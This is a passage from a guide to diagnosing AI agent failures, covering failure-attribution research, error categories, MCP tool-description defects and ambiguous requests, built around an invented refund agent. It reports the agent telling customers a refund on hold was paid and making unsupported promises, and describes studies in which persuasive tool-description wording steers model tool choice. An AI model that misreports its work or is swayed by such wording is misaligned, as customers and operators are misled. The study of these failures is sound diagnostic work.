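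Research on *failure attribution*, the task of finding the step responsible for a failure, uses a stricter definition of that step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) defines the *decisive error* as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one of the paper's examples, a group of agents has to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. At step 12 an agent retrieves the right table, at step 16 another agent overlooks *Demon Slayer* in it, and at step 19 the system answers five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, because the table was correct and the system correctly counted the films it had identified.

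An early error doesn't count if the agent corrects it, so the reader should note the first error the agent didn't correct.

A failure to repair an error can deserve a separate note. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in unsuccessful runs of several rounds, and it allows more than one label per run because causes can interact. The refund agent had a good opportunity to recover at step 4, when the mismatched zip code could have prompted it to reread the customer's message.

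The best place to fix a run may also be after the first error. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis by changing the run and replaying it, and it counts any change that works, even if the change doesn't address the earliest cause. An instruction to recheck the order number whenever a zip code doesn't match wouldn't prevent swapped digits, but it would fix this run and one in which the customer had mistyped the number.

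### From notes to categories

In an invented example, the refund team reads 100 randomly chosen transcripts, including 72 that passed the coded check and 28 that failed. The team writes concrete notes, such as "looked up 7361, customer wrote 7316" or "refund on hold, told customer it was paid". A note like "bad reasoning" would fit almost any failure and wouldn't help anyone fix it. The team puts two notes in the same group if one change to the agent would probably prevent both problems.

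Each group then gets a definition that a second person could apply:

- Name: wrong order number.
- Definition: the agent calls a tool with an order number that neither the customer nor an earlier tool result supplied, and doesn't correct it before the run ends.
- Counts: 7361 instead of 7316.
- Doesn't count: the customer gave the wrong number.

After two rounds of revision, the count looks like this.

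| Category (first uncorrected error) | Failed runs | Passed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a refund on hold as paid | 11 | 0 |
| Acted on an ambiguous request without asking | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong order number | 4 | 0 |
| Promise or fact without support | 1 | 6 |
| Fault in the test itself | 3 | 0 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 |

Six of the seven unsupported promises were in runs that had passed, so the team would have missed those six by reading only failures. Errors in the test caused three of the failures, and those tasks need repair. To address the two largest categories, the team would work on a tool and on how the agent handles vague requests. With 100 transcripts, a count of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 19%, and a count of 8 with about 4% to 15%, so the team can't be sure which problem is more common.

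The table should keep its row for unclear cases even when the count is embarrassing. In the 500 failed runs that *PrefixGuard* sampled, reviewers applied at least one of five labels to 224 runs and found only problems outside those labels in 129. They couldn't assess the remaining 147. Forcing those into a category would have made the counts less accurate, even though the table would have looked more complete.

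Cemri and colleagues refined their definitions of failure over three rounds. In each round, readers labelled transcripts separately, compared the results, and changed, merged or dropped definitions that they had applied differently. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on the transcripts. The final list has 14 kinds of failure, covering faults in a system's design, in coordination between agents and in checking the result. Their kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.88, which is high. But these readers had settled the definitions together, and someone who had only the written list might well agree with them less.

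Other researchers have since used and extended this list widely. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field, describes it as covering more than 1,600 transcripts and highlights its finding that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. A refund team could use the list to check for failures it has overlooked. It shouldn't start from the list, because a reader who already has 14 labels will tend to find those 14 kinds of failure and miss ones specific to refunds, such as reporting a refund on hold as paid.

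### Readers who disagree, change their minds or get tired

Two careful readers can blame different steps for the same failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts label 289 transcripts independently. The experts decided whether each step had helped cause the failure and, if so, explained why and described what the agent should have done. They disagreed about the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases.

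Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what a good run looks like. In one example, one reader expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they don't, while another accepts starting with code and blames a later step. In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of readers who blame them, rather than treating the disagreement as noise to remove. A team can then start with the steps that everyone blamed.

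A shop's written rules should reduce disagreement about what counts as a good run, but they don't eliminate it. Even after a meeting to settle the criteria, the two readers in Im's study disagreed about compliance in about a quarter of runs. For the run with the swapped digits, one reader might blame step 2 and another step 4, where the agent failed to recheck the number. The team learns more by recording both judgments and the reasons for them than by voting.

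A reader's standards also change while reading. Suppose the reader lets phrases like "your money is on its way" pass in the refund agent's first ten transcripts. In the eleventh, a customer has waited two weeks and is furious, and from then on the reader marks the phrase as an unsupported promise. The later standard is probably better, because people often can't say what they want from an agent until they have seen it do something they don't want. Cemri and colleagues changed their definitions while labelling for much the same reason. But whenever a definition changes, someone has to relabel the earlier transcripts, or the count will depend on the order in which people read them.

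Shifts in the reader's standard matter most when a team compares two versions of an agent. If the reader finishes all the old version's transcripts before starting on the new one's, and becomes stricter along the way, the new version will look worse than it is. Mixing the two sets and hiding which version produced each transcript avoids this.

Anthropic lists reviewer fatigue as a weakness of manual reading, along with the time it takes and its uneven coverage. A tired reader skims the tool results, where the digits 7361 appear, and reads the polite final reply. Short sessions help. A team can also measure the problem by slipping a few transcripts from the first day into the last day's pile and comparing the labels.

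### Asking a model which step went wrong

Because reading transcripts is slow, researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive error. Most of them use the Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, which contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In each run, an expert has marked one agent and one step as responsible for the failure. The benchmark's creators tried three ways of asking a model to find the error: giving it the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time until it finds the error, or having it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining transcript contains the error. According to In and colleagues, the models in those first tests did little better than chance at finding the step.

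Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with models from 2026 and added their own, DeFA. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA first links each step to the later steps that used its output. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and what it affected, and tries to determine which correction would have turned the failure into a success. A person can read a long transcript the same way, starting from the wrong result and tracing the information backwards.

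With the simplest method, the model named the exact step in fewer than a fifth of cases, but came within three steps in more than two thirds. That helps a person who is going to read the transcript anyway, but it isn't accurate enough for a program that counts causes automatically.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested open-weight and commercial models on Who&When and found that larger or more capable models didn't do consistently better. Long transcripts remain harder. *FALAT* (2026), another method that follows dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 46.0% of the runs by automatically generated systems, which tend to be short, and in 29.1% of the longer runs by hand-built ones.

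The scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, which contains 12,326 failures with a known cause, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error. On 300 of its text transcripts, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time, and even the simplest method reached about 70%. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, give good reason to doubt that scores on such benchmarks measure diagnosis. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and had it judge the reasoning at each step without seeing the other steps. It still picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning, because inserting the error had left traces in the wording.

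Their results on a second benchmark are more relevant to a team with real failures, because that benchmark mixes inserted errors with ones that agents made on their own.

| Method | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Both methods were right on 50.3% of all the failures, so a team choosing between them by that figure would see a tie. But the classifier is nearly useless on natural failures, the kind the team would have. The exact gap is uncertain because there were only 55 natural failures, and most were in a different kind of task from the inserted ones.

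In and colleagues have another objection to the low scores on Who&When. If experts often disagree about which step caused a failure, a benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark reasonable answers wrong. The models did well when the researchers asked them several times and compared their answers with those of all three experts. The researchers conclude that the poor results came mainly from the benchmark. That may explain many of the misses but hardly all of them, since some errors, such as overlooking a film in a table, are mistakes under any strategy.

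Replaying the run avoids some of the argument. The refund team could restart the invented run from step 2 with the number 7316, restart it from the original step, and compare the success rates. Each version needs several restarts, because the agent might fail or recover by chance.

### Asking a model to sort the failures

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) automates the later steps of the method as well. It describes each task as a list of subgoals in plain language, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". A judge, GPT-4.1, decides several times whether the agent met each subgoal and explains each decision. The pipeline collects the subgoals the judge marked unmet at least once and turns the explanations into short error labels. If the judgments conflict, it uses the most common label. Another prompt then groups similar labels into categories, keeping errors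 that involve different tools separate.

To check the tool's labels, people wrote their own from the transcripts and the subgoals, then judged whether the two sets meant the same thing. The labels differed on 6% to 23% of subgoals, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but each comparison covered only 27 to 40 subgoals. The figures also appear to include subgoals that the agent met, which had no error to label, so the rate of disagreement about actual errors could be higher.

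A model seems to do worse when it has to use someone else's categories. On *Who&When Pro*, DeFA usually found the step where the failure occurred, but it chose the right type of failure in at most 41% of runs. Cemri and colleagues got better results when they gave a model their definitions, and its recall was 0.77 on the failures that experts had labelled. The two figures measure different things on different data, but neither is high enough to justify doing without human readers.

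Chong and colleagues also added the errors they found to the agents' instructions. Most scores rose on everyday phone tasks such as messages and reminders, but on five difficult airline tasks some rose and others fell. The error notes helped more consistently when a person had edited them first.

One of their airline runs shows how counting labels can mislead. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini invented a price of $2,613, which was higher than the real cost, so it never made the booking. Three more errors followed. A tool that labels every unmet subgoal records these consequences along with the original error, and they can easily outnumber it. A reader following the rule about first errors would note only the invented price.

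The tool also checks only the subgoals on its list, so if none of them mentions promises to the customer, it won't count a promise of a free lamp as an error. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss a database change that silently failed, because it has only the transcript to work from.

Summaries can also omit the details that reveal a failure. A model could summarise the run with the swapped digits as "The agent couldn't match the customer's zip code to the order and correctly declined the refund." Someone who read only that summary would approve of the agent, because it leaves out the two order numbers. DeFA uses summaries to fit long transcripts into the model's input, but it bases its final decision on the detailed content of the suspicious steps. People can likewise use summaries to decide which parts of the original transcript to read.

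### Turning a category into a check

Once a category has a good definition, the team often doesn't need people to count it any more. The definition of "wrong order number" refers only to numbers in the transcript, so a short program can apply most of it:

```python
def order_number_has_source(request, calls):
    seen = numbers_in(request)
    for call in calls:
        if call.order and call.order not in seen:
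            return False
        seen |= numbers_in(call.result)
    return True
```

`numbers_in` is a helper that collects the numbers in a text. The program returns `False` at step 2 of the invented run because 7361 isn't in the customer's message or any earlier result. Unlike the full check for the lamp task, the program can run without being given the right order, so it also works on real customers' requests.

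The team should first try the program on the 100 transcripts it has already read. The program should flag the four runs in the category, and the team should check any others it flags. It would also flag an agent that looked up the wrong order, noticed and corrected itself, which the definition excludes. So the team might record the program's result for every run but fail a run only if the agent never corrected itself. The team can then run the program on every saved transcript. Four cases in 100 put the true rate between about 2% and 10%, and a count over several thousand runs would narrow that range considerably.

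"Acted on an ambiguous request without asking" needs a model judge, because code can't easily tell whether a request is ambiguous. The category becomes a line in the rubric:

- Criterion: if the request fits more than one order, item or amount, and the tools don't settle which, the agent asks before changing anything.
- Pass: the order contains two kettles, and the agent asks which one broke.
- Fail: the agent refunds one of them without asking.

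The team can use the eight transcripts in this category, along with some in which the agent did ask, as examples for the rubric and cases for testing the judge. Eight is too few to measure the judge's recall well, so the team would have to label more.

Each category can also supply new test tasks, as long as they reproduce the conditions that caused the failure. For the swapped digits, the test database has to contain both order 7316 and order 7361. If it contained only 7316, `find_order` would return an error for 7361, and the agent would probably notice its mistake and pass without being tested on the problem the reader found.

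## Finding and fixing failures caused by tool descriptions

In the invented count of 100 transcripts, the refund agent's most common failure was reporting a refund on hold as paid when the tool had returned only "request received". When failures cluster around one tool, rewriting a sentence or two of its description may fix them with less work than changing the model.

### What the model receives

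An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent harness gets the list of tools from each connected server and puts their descriptions into the model's prompt. Each description includes an *input schema*, which lists the tool's parameters and their types, such as text or number. The tool's code stays on the server, so the model's only information about the tool is its description.

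In an invented example, the model might receive only this about the refund tool:

```
name: issue_refund
description: Refunds an order.
parameters: order (text), amount (number)
```

A description this thin can cause four kinds of failure.

- *A missed call.* The agent doesn't use a tool it needs. If the description of `get_policy` is just "Returns text", the agent may answer a question about deadlines from general knowledge.
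- *A wrong tool.* The shop adds a tool called `cancel_order`, described as "Gives customers their money back", and the agent uses it for a broken lamp.
- *A wrong argument.* The code expects the amount in cents, the agent enters 40 for a $40 refund, and the customer gets 40 cents.
- *A misread result.* The agent takes "request received" to mean that the shop has paid.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the most common failures are wrong tools and wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A schema prevents only some of these failures. It can require text for a date without specifying whether to write it as "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". *JTPRO* (2026) found that wrong argument values often limited success on a synthetic set of business tools, even when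 the agent picked the right tool.

### A stock-price tool with unnamed dates

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, use a Yahoo Finance data server to illustrate a wrong argument in a tool call. Its `get_historical_stock_prices` tool has a `period` parameter. According to the description, the model should use either this parameter or "start and end", but the description never lists start and end as parameters or gives a date format.

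In their scenario, a financial company builds an assistant on this server. It works well while users ask for the last month of prices. Then they start asking questions like "What happened around last March?" The tool description doesn't make clear how to request a range of dates, so the model uses `period` and fetches several years of prices. Responses slow down and costs rise because all those prices go into the model's next prompt. The calls succeed, so the engineers find the problem only when they examine the large results in their logs.

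The company then tries a modified copy of the server with explicit `start_date` and `end_date` parameters in yyyy-mm-dd format. The model now requests only the dates it needs.

This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Hasan and colleagues give no success rates for it. Besides clarifying the wording, the fix named two parameters, which helps only if the tool's code accepts them.

### What fuller descriptions changed

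To find out how common such defects are, Hasan and colleagues collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on its statement of purpose, guidance on use, limitations, explanation of parameters, examples and overall completeness. An average below 3 on any of these counted as a defect.

By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. About 90% didn't state the tool's limitations, a similar share gave too little guidance on when to use it, and 56% didn't explain its purpose clearly. PayPal's official tool for creating invoices had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers did no better than those run by volunteers.

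The 97.1% depends on a demanding standard, and 44% of the tools would pass if only the statement of purpose counted. A low score also doesn't mean that agents fail with the tool, so the researchers tested agents' performance separately. They had GPT-4.1-mini write fuller descriptions, with examples and limitations drawn from real calls. Four models then attempted the 231 tasks of MCP-Universe, a benchmark whose graders include programs that check the results.

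| Model | Success, original | Success, fuller | Steps, original | Steps, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67.46%. Hasan and colleagues also split the results into 24 combinations of model and subject area. Success rose in 13 and fell in four.

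The comparison is weaker than these precise figures suggest. For the first three models, the researchers didn't rerun the original descriptions. They took those scores from the benchmark's own paper, so anything else that differed between the two sets of runs could have affected the results. Qwen3-Next is the only model they ran both ways. Its success rose by 5.6 points, close to the median, but its steps *fell* by 26%. The evidence that fuller descriptions make agents take more steps therefore comes entirely from comparisons with another team's runs. (Qwen3-Next also received a shorter version, without examples or explanations of parameters, because its context window is smaller. That could explain some of the difference.)

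The 16.67% is also weak evidence of harm. Three of the four declines were one task each, which could easily be chance. The largest, for GLM-4.5 on web searches, was five tasks out of 55, but the researchers had also switched search servers for those tasks.

The researchers then tried shorter combinations of the new material. On financial tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 67.5% of the time with only the purpose and the guidance, compared with 57.5% with the full description. The guidance for the stock-price tool included the fact that the end date should be one day later than expected, which the model could hardly have guessed. The omitted limitations included a confusing remark about a contradiction in the tool. On map and navigation tasks, however, the full description did best, with 31% success compared with 20% for purpose and guidance alone. The financial gap was only four tasks out of 40, and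 the researchers identified the best combination after seeing the scores, so a repeat would probably show a smaller gap.

Leaving out the examples made no significant difference, but Anthropic reports that sample calls raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in an internal test of complex parameters. The two findings are compatible because a sample call helps most when a tool has many optional or nested parameters whose proper use the schema can't express, while a tool that takes only an order number probably doesn't need a sample call.

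### Why more use doesn't mean better results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger collection of 10,831 servers in *From Docs to Descriptions*. They had a language model compare the tools' descriptions with their code, which can reveal false statements as well as omissions. They grouped the problems into 18 types. The most common was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases, though a name that appears on two servers causes trouble only when an agent uses both. They also counted 3,449 cases where the description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 where it didn't describe what the tool returns.

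They then tested how wording affects an agent's choice of tool. For ten kinds of server, they wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect and tried to keep everything else the same. GPT-4o-mini chose tools for 1,000 requests. The table shows how often it chose the tool in each case.

| Quality of the description | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| States what the tool does and when to use it | 17.8% | 6.2% |
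| Matches the code | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Covers parameters, results and side effects | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Avoids clutter | 10.6% | 9.1% |

A clear statement of purpose mattered most for bare requests such as "Read file." Complete information mattered more when the request itself was detailed.

In another test, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose the server with the new description 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. They didn't compare this with how often the model chose that server before the rewrite, so the effect of the rewriting is uncertain.

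This design can show that wording affects selection, at least for one small model, but not that users get better results, because the experiment ended once the model had picked a tool. When all five servers do the same job, the choice may make no difference to the user. The result for accuracy is also odd, because the model had no access to the code and couldn't check the descriptions against it. It presumably favoured more precise text, and a precise but false description might have done just as well.

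In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later retitled *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*), Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) more directly separated how often models use a tool from how useful it is. They gave models two tools that were identical except for a sentence added to one description, which said that the tool was the most effective for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a more than sevenfold difference. The added sentence didn't make the model more successful overall, since it used at least one of the two tools correctly in 78.9% of cases, compared with 81.0% when both had the same description.

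Persuasive wording can also lead an agent to choose a worse tool. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on choices between two tools, one of which had too low a limit for the job, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file. The model chose the inadequate tool in 16% of trials. Adding praise such as "world-class" to that tool's description raised this to 51%. Listing the limits in separate fields and removing the praise raised correct choices from 49% to 88%. When two listings were identical, the model chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second, so side-by-side comparisons of descriptions have to test both orders.

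The refund team has only one refund tool, so it gains nothing from making that tool more attractive to the agent. Adding "call this whenever possible" to the description of `issue_refund` might reduce missed refunds but increase wrong ones. The team should judge a new description by whether the agent completes its tasks, including those in which it should not call the tool.

### Overlapping tools

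Tool descriptions that are clear individually can still cause problems when combined. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term *tool-space interference* for tools that work well separately but make an agent less effective together. In its example, a team of agents can reach the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. Changing the branch (the version of the code they are working on) in the browser doesn't change it on the command line, so one agent may continue working on the wrong version.

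In a survey of 1,470 servers, Microsoft found 775 tools whose names clashed with another tool's. The most common name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Some harnesses avoid clashes by adding the server's name as a prefix to the tool's name, while others stop with an error. Prefixes won't help a model choose between `web_search` and `search_web` if both descriptions could apply.

The number of tools also affects how well a model chooses among them. In *JTPRO*, the model chose the right tool less often as the collection grew, and showing it only the 20 most relevant tools recovered only part of the loss. Anthropic had more success with a search function that lets the model load descriptions when it needs them. The search function raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 79.5% to 88.1% on tests with large tool collections. A shop with four or five tools doesn't need one.

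The simplest fix is to remove or merge tools. If the shop needs both `issue_refund` and `cancel_order`, each description should specify when to use the other. For example, the description of `issue_refund` could be "Use for orders the customer has received. For orders that haven't shipped, use `cancel_order`."

*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) describes a practical way to write such boundaries for an agent's *skills*, which are packages of instructions that it loads when they seem relevant. The researchers collected requests for which the agent had wrongly chosen a skill and requests for which it had wrongly passed one over, then had a language model use both to rewrite the skill's description. One rewrite achieved most of the available improvement. Both kinds of mistake are important to include because a description written only to prevent missed calls tends to make the agent choose the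 skill when it shouldn't.

### Oversized results and unhelpful errors

A tool's results go into the prompt as well, so they can mislead the model or crowd out other information. In Microsoft's tests, half the tools returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one averaged 557,766, more than GPT-5 can take in at once.

In Anthropic's example of an address book, a tool that returns every contact makes the model read them all, while one that searches by name returns only the relevant few. Anthropic recommends filtering results, splitting them into pages and setting sensible limits on their length. Its coding agent, Claude Code, cuts off tool results at 25,000 tokens by default. A shortened result should include a notice that something is missing and instructions for getting the rest. Otherwise, the agent may conclude that an order doesn't exist when it is on the second page.

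Error messages need the same care, since the agent's next step depends on them. Microsoft found a search tool that failed with "error: job" and another that returned "Please retry with 0 or fewer IDs." If the refund tool returns "invalid amount," the model has to guess what to change, but it can correct the call if the message is "Amount must be in whole cents. For $40, send 4000."

MCP lets a server mark a result as an error, but many servers omit the mark, so some failures look like successful results. Of 5,983 unmarked results in Microsoft's survey, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 described an error. An agent in normal use might encounter fewer unmarked errors, because a program generated the survey's calls and couldn't log in to many of the services.

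Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused 21 failures on ten servers, mostly by calling tools that don't exist or sending bad arguments. Three of the failures carried no error mark. Missing marks affect the team's statistics as well as the agent, because a program that counts only marked errors will miss the other failures. The error text usually identified the cause, but none of the 21 results contained a complete corrected request.

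### A diagnostic procedure

With these causes in mind, a team can look for a faulty description in five steps.

1. **Count errors by tool.** The team divides the errors by the number of calls, so that a popular tool doesn't look bad merely because the agent uses it often. Anthropic suggests that many invalid-parameter errors point to an unclear description or missing examples, and many redundant calls to badly chosen limits on the size of results. The team should also count failed runs by the tool involved in the first uncorrected error, because a misread result may produce no error message.
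2. **Read the reasoning before the bad calls.** The visible reasoning may show what the model assumed, such as "the amount is in dollars". It is a clue rather than proof, because a model's account of its choices can be incomplete or wrong, so the reader should compare it with the arguments the model actually sent.
3. **Change one description at a time,** so that the cause of any difference is clear.
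4. **Rerun the same tasks several times with the old and new versions.** The size of the effect the team hopes to detect determines the number of runs.
5. **Confirm the result on held-out tasks,** meaning tasks that nobody used while writing the description. They should include some in which the agent ought to choose another tool or do nothing.

When Anthropic launched web search in Claude, it found that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its search queries, which skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. The queries were valid, so an error count would not have revealed the problem, but anyone reading them could have noticed it.

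In an invented example, the refund team applies the procedure to refunds on hold. The error count for `issue_refund` looks normal, but the transcripts show that the agent repeatedly takes "request received" to mean that the shop has paid. In one run, the reasoning reads, "The refund went through, so I can tell the customer." The team writes a new description:

> Refunds an order. If the result is "request received", the refund is on hold and no money has moved. Tell the customer that staff need to approve it.

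The team also tries keeping the old description and changing the tool's code so that the result reads "Refund on hold. No money paid. Staff must add a reason code." The team runs each version ten times on 12 tasks it used while editing, eight held-out tasks with a refund on hold, and 20 tasks with ordinary refunds. A run passes if the agent handles the refund correctly and reports its status truthfully.

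| Version | Tasks used while editing | Held-out tasks | Ordinary refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 25% | 91% |
| New description | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| Clearer result | 97% | 96% | 91% |

In this invented case, both repairs work on the held-out tasks and neither noticeably affects ordinary refunds. The team would choose the clearer tool result because the model sees the explanation when it needs it. The team could then test whether adding the new description helps further.

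### Description, code or model?

Before rewriting a tool's description, the team should call the tool by hand with arguments it knows to be correct. If the tool refunds the wrong amount, the code is at fault, and a better description would at most help the agent avoid the bug. Such faults are common. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) sorted 407 bug reports about MCP servers. Most concerned the server's setup, its tools or its connection to the harness, and only about 7% concerned documentation. In their survey of developers, the most widely encountered fault was in handling a tool's response. However, bug reports probably understate the problem of poor descriptions, because a vague description rarely causes a crash.

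If the tool works, the team can show its description and a customer's request to a colleague who has never seen the code, and ask the colleague to write the call. If the colleague enters 40 instead of 4000, or has to ask which unit to use, the description is at fault. The team should copy the description from the prompt the model received, in case the harness shortened it or left part of it out.

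If the tool works and its description plainly states the rule but the agent still breaks it, the model is the most likely cause. Running the same tasks with other models gives further evidence. If several models send dollars instead of cents, the description is probably unclear, but if only one does, that model may have trouble following it. This check isn't conclusive, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

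The best place to fix a fault is not always where it originates. The unnecessary "2025" seems to come from the model, yet Anthropic fixed it with a better description. The refund tool's vague result comes from its code, but if another company runs the server, the shop may have to settle for a description that explains the result. Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces tool descriptions without changing the server, so a team can test its own wording even for tools it doesn't control.

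### A controlled test of edited tools

Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Netflix ran the most careful test of such repairs. In *AT-AT*, they gave a coding agent the transcripts of earlier runs and let it edit both the descriptions and the code of a set of tools. They tested the edited tools on a corrected version of *τ²-bench*, with GPT-4.1 as the customer service agent and 30 runs of each held-out task. In a separate experiment, the coding agent could change only the descriptions.

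| Tasks | Original tools | Descriptions and code edited | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 59.2% | 51.3% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Telecom | 29.5% | 36.8% | 31.2% |

They compared each version with the original using a *paired permutation test*. This test pairs the old and new results for each task, randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within the pairs many times, and counts how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large as the real one. That happened about 0.3% of the time for the telecom gain of 7.25 points and 23% of the time for the airline gain of 7 points, so the airline result remained uncertain even with 30 runs per task. Editing descriptions alone produced no change distinguishable from chance.

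The telecom result supports fixing what a tool returns as well as its description. One original telecom tool reported a customer's data use and the plan's limit, leaving the agent to work out whether any data remained. An edited version could return the remaining amount directly. The comparison with editing descriptions alone isn't fully controlled, because in that experiment the transcripts were available to the coding agent as files but weren't in its prompt.

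Rewriting can also make agents less successful. An adapted version of DRAFT, an older method that rewrites only documentation, lowered the telecom success rate to 25.6%, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ravichandran and colleagues also edited the descriptions, but not the code, on three servers that Netflix employees use. On held-out tasks, tool calls fell by 24% to 33%. On one server, which searches and summarises workplace messages, errors fell from 73 to 37, but the agent completed none of the five tasks before or after the change. On another server, the agent completed eight of 11 tasks, up from six, but 11 is too few tasks to draw a conclusion.

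A description that helps one model may not help another. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the descriptions of a set of office tools by adding or removing one piece of information at a time. For 12 of the 17 kinds of information, the direction of the effect differed among GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, removing the labels that marked parameters as optional lowered success for GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised it by 7.5 points for Haiku. Small effects can change direction by chance, so some of these differences may not be real. When Ravichandran and colleagues optimised tools using transcripts from five models, the average changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

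An MCP server normally gives the same tool descriptions to every agent that connects, so its developer has to test them with several models. The refund team's descriptions only have to work with one model, but the team should rerun its description tests whenever it changes that model.

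## Finding and fixing failures caused by unclear requests

In the invented refund team example, eight of the 100 runs failed because the agent acted on an ambiguous request without asking the customer to clarify. Better tool descriptions would hardly have helped, because only the customer knew the missing fact. A test author can fix a task that is ambiguous by accident, but customers will keep writing ambiguous messages, so the agent has to be able to handle them.

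### What a request can leave out

An *underspecified request* omits information the agent needs to do what the user wants, or states it ambiguously. Here are four invented messages to the refund agent.

- *Missing goal.* "The kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked." The customer may want a refund, a replacement or only to complain.
- *Missing context.* "Please refund my cracked kettle." Without an order number, or an email address and zip code, the agent can't find the order.
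- *Missing constraint.* "Please refund the cracked kettle in order 4417." The customer has cancelled the card they paid with and doesn't want the money sent there, but forgets to mention it.
- *Ambiguous phrase.* "Please refund the kettle in order 5208." That order contains a $40 kettle and a $55 kettle.

A missing constraint is the hardest problem to notice because the request looks complete and the agent can carry it out without meeting an obstacle.

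Researchers classify these gaps slightly differently. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has six kinds because it allows for ambiguity in a goal, context or a constraint. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates inputs, such as which file to use, from other context, such as what a piece of jargon means. For a team that wants to fix the problem, where to find the missing fact matters more than how to classify it. The customer knows which kettle broke, the shop's records show what the order contains, and the shop's policy sets the rules.

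### Reasonable runs that look like inconsistency

Suppose the invented agent gets the message about order 5208 ten times. It refunds $40 in five runs and $55 in two, and in the other three it asks which kettle broke. Each refund follows a possible reading of "the kettle", and the usual randomness in the model's output only determines which reading the agent picks. But if the task's author expected a question, the success rate is 30% and the agent looks erratic.

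The team can test whether the request's wording caused the failures by adding the missing details. If the agent succeeds in all ten runs of "Please refund the $40 kettle in order 5208", the variation came from the original wording. If it still refunds $55 in two of them, the team should look for another cause, such as the way `find_order` lists the items.

### Finished work that broke the rules

Huang and colleagues measured how each kind of gap affects agents. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as scheduling meetings and setting directory permissions, from two existing benchmarks. Each task has a fully specified version and six versions with a gap. In one task, the agent is asked for the number of lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, it is asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with a missing goal, it is given little more than the file's location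 and the access rules. Five models (two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, two from DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3) attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Code graded each run on *completion* and *compliance*, and a run had to meet both to count as a success. Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it broke none of the constraints in the full version of the task, including any missing from the version the agent received.

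| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Completion fell by an average of 57.2 points across the two versions with an unclear goal. Most of those runs broke no rule but ended without the required work. Unclear context lowered completion by 51.3 points, and those runs used the most tokens, perhaps because the agents spent time comparing possible sources.

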